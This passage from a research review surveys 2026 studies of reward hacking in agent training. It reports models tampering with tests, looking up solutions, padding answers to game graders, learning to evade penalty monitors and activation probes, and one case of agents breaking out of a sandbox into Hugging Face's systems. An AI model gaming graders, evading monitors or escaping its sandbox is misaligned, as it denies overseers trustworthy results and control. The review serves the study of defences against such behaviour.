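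Part of the drop may also come from how exploits are counted. Any read of the metadata folder counts as an exploit, and the hardened environment has no such folder. Some models may have opened the folder and then done the work anyway, in which case removing it lowers their exploit rate without changing how they solve the task. In other runs the removal did change the work. For example, o3 went on to extract the log identifiers honestly. Thaman states that the baseline contains no seeded exploits, but the same paper lists decoy files among its contents, and the reduced-access policy removes the folder that holds them. If opening a decoy counts as an exploit, part of the improvement follows automatically from removing that folder.

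None of the 13 models was trained in the hardened environment. At a starting exploit rate of 0.8%, 10,000 training episodes would include about 80 exploits, and the algorithm would reinforce any that earned reward.

### Attempts that earned nothing

Hardening can make hacks ineffective without making them rare. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 combinations of model and agent software on 20 large programming projects, such as porting Kubernetes to another language or building a copy of Slack. Agents had two to ten hours per project. Each combination attempted every project five times, for 1,300 runs in total.

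Before accepting a project, the researchers had an agent search for ways to pass the graders without doing the work, and they fixed the flaws it found. During the runs, the system restricted network access on some projects and scanned for submissions that merely imitated the required program. On four of the projects, another agent also operated the finished application. The reward on those four was the lower of the automatic tests' score and that agent's score, so a submission had to satisfy both.

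A language model then read the record of every run and gave it a suspicion score. In 13.8% of runs, the agent took at least one step towards an exploit, such as probing the grader or opening a solution file. In 132 runs (10.2%), the submitted work contained a deliberate bypass, but none of these runs earned a reward. The share of runs with a bypass was 26.0% for GPT-5.5, 22.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7.

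Desai and colleagues report no comparable set of runs on unprotected graders, so this result doesn't measure a reduction. Some successful hacks may also have gone uncounted, because the auditing model saw the grader's output and could more easily spot a hack the grader had caught than one it had missed. Even among hacks of the kind the auditing model can find, zero successes in 132 is compatible with a true success rate of about 2%.

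Still, the result shows why an exploit rate alone can mislead a designer. These environments look much worse than Thaman's hardened one by the rate of submitted bypasses, although the projects are too different for the rates to be comparable. How often a bypass earns reward matters more for training. An agent that keeps getting zero for cheating has no incentive to continue, though Desai and colleagues didn't train any agents to test whether the attempts would stop.

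### A monitor in the training loop

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) kept training a model in an environment they had already hardened. The tasks come from real changes to software on GitHub, and an agent earns reward if the project's tests pass. To harden the environment, the team had removed later commits from each project's history, because these could reveal the fix, and had cut network access where a task didn't need it.

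The team then reviewed what agents did during the tasks. Agents passed in 60.0% of all episodes, but in 41.5% of those where they tampered with the test machinery and 72.3% of those where they retrieved a copy of the solution. The team infer that hardening had removed the advantage of tampering but not of looking up the answer. That's plausible, but agents may also tamper mostly when they are stuck, which alone would lower their pass rate.

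The team added a behaviour monitor to deal with the remaining shortcuts. It reads each episode's full record, including commands, network access and edits, and looks for listed patterns such as opening the original pull request (the proposed change that contains the fix). A match triggers a penalty on the tokens involved. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent inspects recent episodes, especially those that passed the tests or set off the monitor. Any new shortcut that recurs goes onto the list.

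| Average over three SWE-Bench benchmarks | Trained without the monitor | Trained with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Triggered the monitor | 37.76% | 1.31% |
| Passed the tests and triggered the monitor ("hacked resolved") | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed the tests without triggering it ("clean resolved") | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The last row is the sum of the two above it. In that row, the reward can easily mislead, because the model trained without the monitor looks almost eight points better on test results alone.

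This evidence is weakened by the use of the same monitor to train the model and measure the result. A shortcut missing from the list would count as clean. The fall in total passes suggests that the model stopped using some shortcuts that worked, because hiding them all from the monitor would have left the pass rate unchanged. The rise in clean passes is harder to interpret. Some may come from tasks that the agent could already solve, but that counted as hacked before because it looked at the original fix.

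In their introduction, the team credit these gains to the monitor together with a task-quality judge, but the comparison varies only the monitor. The judge is an agent that filters out tasks with unclear instructions or tests that don't match the instructions. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on two benchmarks and left the third about the same. The team don't report how filtering affected hacking, but it may well have reduced it, since the agents in EvilGenie hardcoded answers mostly on the few problems whose tests were faulty.

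The same paper contains some training evidence for re-running an agent's output. For web pages, the team compared judges that rely on source code and still images with one that also records a browser clicking through the page. Under the first kind, the model learned to raise its score by writing longer and longer code. Under the interactive judge, code length stayed stable and the model did better on test tasks. Code length is the only sign of hacking they report.

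### Penalties that a model learns to evade

A monitor can also fail completely. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), Wong, Engels and Nanda trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on programming problems with a deliberate loophole. The grader calls a function named `run_tests()`, so a solution can replace the real tests by defining its own function with that name. A solution gets a reward of 0.5 for compiling and 3 for passing. They ran every experiment ten times, with the problems in a different order each time. With no monitor, the model ended up hacking in all ten runs.

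Two monitors subtracted reward when they detected a hack. One was a larger language model that read the answer. The other was a probe, a small classifier that reads the trained model's internal activations. Most runs still ended in hacking, and the models solved far fewer problems than models trained with the loophole closed.

The models had learned to get past the monitors. In runs with the language-model judge, 29% of hacks came with a block of explanation after the code, compared with 5% in unmonitored runs. The share with labeled, printed test cases rose from 5% to 21%. In runs with a probe, the model first exploited mistakes the probe already made. Later, its internal activations shifted so that the probe no longer detected the hack.

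Random errors did less harm. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that know the truth but give the wrong verdict in a random share of cases. Those with 70% or 90% accuracy suppressed hacking at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate before training. A penalty of 3 at 90% accuracy shows why. A hack earns 3.5 and loses 3 in nine cases out of ten, while an honest attempt passes about 35% of the time and gets a wrongful penalty in one case out of ten:

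$$\text{hack: } 3.5 - 0.9 \times 3 = 0.8, \qquad \text{honest: } 0.5 + 0.35 \times 3 - 0.1 \times 3 = 1.25.$$

Honest work earns more reward, and the model can't change this by adding a comment, because the errors have no pattern it could learn. With a real monitor, the 0.9 falls during training.

Adding more judges wouldn't have helped much, because training against one judge led to errors that other judges shared. In three of the runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training dropped by 43%. On the same answers, the accuracy of three judges not used in that training dropped by 30% to 34%.

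Using easier problems also reduced hacking. When the model could solve 49% of the problems at the start instead of 20%, six out of ten unmonitored runs ended in hacking instead of all ten. More capable judges lost less accuracy during training. Stronger penalties suppressed more hacking but made evasion more attractive, and with the heaviest graded penalty, 40% of runs collapsed into giving only wrong answers. Dropping the episodes flagged by the probe from training, instead of penalizing them, prevented the shift in activations, but the model could still exploit the probe's existing mistakes.

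The researchers applied these lessons to two other tasks. In a medical chat task, where the flawed reward favoured agreeing with the patient, the improved interventions lowered the hacking rate by 22 to 23 percentage points compared with no monitor, down to the level of a model trained without the flaw. In a task of writing short biographies, where inventing facts raised the reward, a better judge with a lower threshold and easier data cut hacking by 86 points, but the improved probe cut it by only 9. The ICML abstract of *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* made a stronger claim, that hacking fell from 70–100% to 0%. The later version claims that hacking returned to its level before training "in some interventions".

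An earlier study of the same model, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, also reported that its best interventions matched training without the loophole. This is consistent with the failures, which came from monitors applied without tuning. A designer with an unfamiliar environment can't know in advance which setting will work best. Wong and colleagues conclude that monitoring is "not a substitute for careful environment design".

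### Which grader errors do damage

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a setting in which a program can calculate the true quality of the agent's work, which researchers can only estimate in most training experiments. A set of rules allows or blocks an action according to ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and earlier violations. The model must explain a decision by naming the features that mattered. There are only 124,416 possible cases, so the program can work out which features those are. The true score is the F1 score for the named features, which combines precision and recall, minus penalties for excessive length and for misstating the decision.

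They trained a four-billion-parameter model for 150 steps on this exact score, and separately on several flawed graders. The model's true score before training was 0.731.

| What the grader rewarded | True score after training (one or two runs) |
| --- | --- |
| The exact score | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Naming enough features to settle the decision, extras ignored | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Naming the important features, extras ignored | 0.692 |
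| Stating the decision correctly, reasons ignored | 0.714 |
| The exact score, with each feature misread 5% of the time | 0.821 |
| The same with 15% | 0.678, 0.648 |
| The exact score under outdated rules | 0.875, 0.840 |

In the first run with the grader that checks only whether an answer names enough features, the grader's score rose to 0.940 while the true score fell. The model had learned to pad its answers. In one example from late in the run, it named eight features when three settled the decision.

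That grader has the same gap as a state check with a postcondition but no frame condition. An agent that isn't sure which order to refund could refund all of them and pass a check that covers only the right one. Unlike the duplicate payment request in AppWorld, the extra refunds raise the chance of earning reward, so training will reinforce them.

The grader that looked only at the decision failed in a different way, by giving equal rewards to the answers within a group. Nearly every answer stated the decision correctly, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps. The outdated rules did no visible harm because they still ranked better explanations above worse ones in nearly all cases.

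Before training, the researchers tested each grader on pairs of explanations of known quality and counted how often it preferred the worse one. The rate was 50% for the grader that checked only the decision, 21% for the one that ignored extras as long as the features sufficed, and 2–4% for two versions of the outdated rules. This rate, together with whether a grader scored too high or too low on average, predicted which graders the model would exploit. This is the best evidence so far that a test with planted errors can predict what happens in training.

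These experiments aren't enough to predict the size of the effect. In ten further training runs with different software, models and settings, the grader that ignored extras lowered the true score every time, and by more than two standard errors in seven of them. But the loss was between 0.02 and 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the original experiments, and five attempts to explain the difference failed. The models were also small, and they wrote explanations instead of carrying out long tasks.

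### How long a fixed grader lasts

The Qwen Team conclude that "no fixed reward function can remain effective as policy capability continues to grow". They argue that a test only approximates what people want, so some unwanted outputs will always pass, and a stronger model is better at finding them. The agent also learns faster than the grader, because it gets feedback from every episode, while the grader improves only when somebody notices a hack.

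The team also cite Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program behaves as intended. This argument is weaker because a milestone check only has to judge one kind of output in one environment, and it can sometimes do so exactly, as Arunkumar and colleagues' program does.

Their own experience supports the main claim, since their hardened environment still left room to look up solutions and they had to keep adding patterns to the monitor. The repair loop for Terminal Bench graders also supports it, because Claude Opus 5 could still beat most of the repaired graders when it saw their source. Thaman likewise expects diminishing returns unless environments keep changing with the models.

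Hardening can still help. Thaman's four defences together cut the exploit rate sharply without measurably reducing task success. The repaired Terminal Bench graders were also harder to exploit than the originals when tested against stronger models that had not been used in the repairs. When Helff and colleagues trained a model on renamed logic puzzles, its reward stayed close to its real performance for all 500 steps.

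A defence probably lasts longer if it removes what a whole group of fakes needs than if it blocks one fake. A pattern that flags visits to one website fails once the agent finds a copy of the solution somewhere else. Renaming the trains defeats every list of train names, no matter how capable the model that wrote it. Cutting off the network removes online answers for any agent that stays in its sandbox, but some agents get out. Wong and colleagues cite a case in which agents running an internal OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, while working on a cybersecurity benchmark.

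None of these studies trained a model against a well-hardened grader until the grader failed, so they can't show how much time hardening buys.

### The results side by side

The percentages below are comparable only within a row. "Before" means without the technique. In the training experiments, the "before" figure comes from a separate run, not from an earlier stage of the same run.

| Technique | Measurement | Before | After | Tested in training? |
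| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One of four environment defences (Thaman) | Exploit rate | 6.5% | 3.8–5.2% | No |
| All four together (Thaman) | Exploit rate | 6.5% | 0.8% | No |
| Several layers of grader protection (Desai and colleagues) | Submitted bypasses that earned reward | Not measured | 0 of 132 | No |
| Separate grader on Terminal Bench (October study) | Attack success rate, no hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | No |
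| Separate grader plus repair loop (October study) | Attack success rate, no hints | 69.9% | 12.1% | No |
| The same, attacker sees the source | Attack success rate | 99.3% | 63.1% | No |
| Count assertions in AppWorld (Abrich) | Planted duplicates accepted | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | No |
| Renamed puzzles (Helff and colleagues) | Gap between reward and score on renamed puzzles, out of 10 | About 3.5 | Close to 0 | Yes |
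| Audits of a quarter of accepted answers (Moya and colleagues) | Correct answers after training | 2.2% | 95.2% | Yes |
| Style check on messages (Gaia2) | Hacking rate | Not reported | Not reported | Yes |
| Behaviour monitor (*The Verification Horizon*) | Passed the tests with a detected shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% | Yes |
| Untuned penalties on Qwen3-4B (Wong and colleagues) | Training runs that ended in hacking | All | Most | Yes |
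| Better judge, lower threshold, easier data (Wong and colleagues) | Hacking rate in biographies | | 86 points lower | Yes |
| Exact score instead of one that ignores extras (Arunkumar and colleagues) | True score after training, first run of each | 0.667 | 0.838 | Yes |
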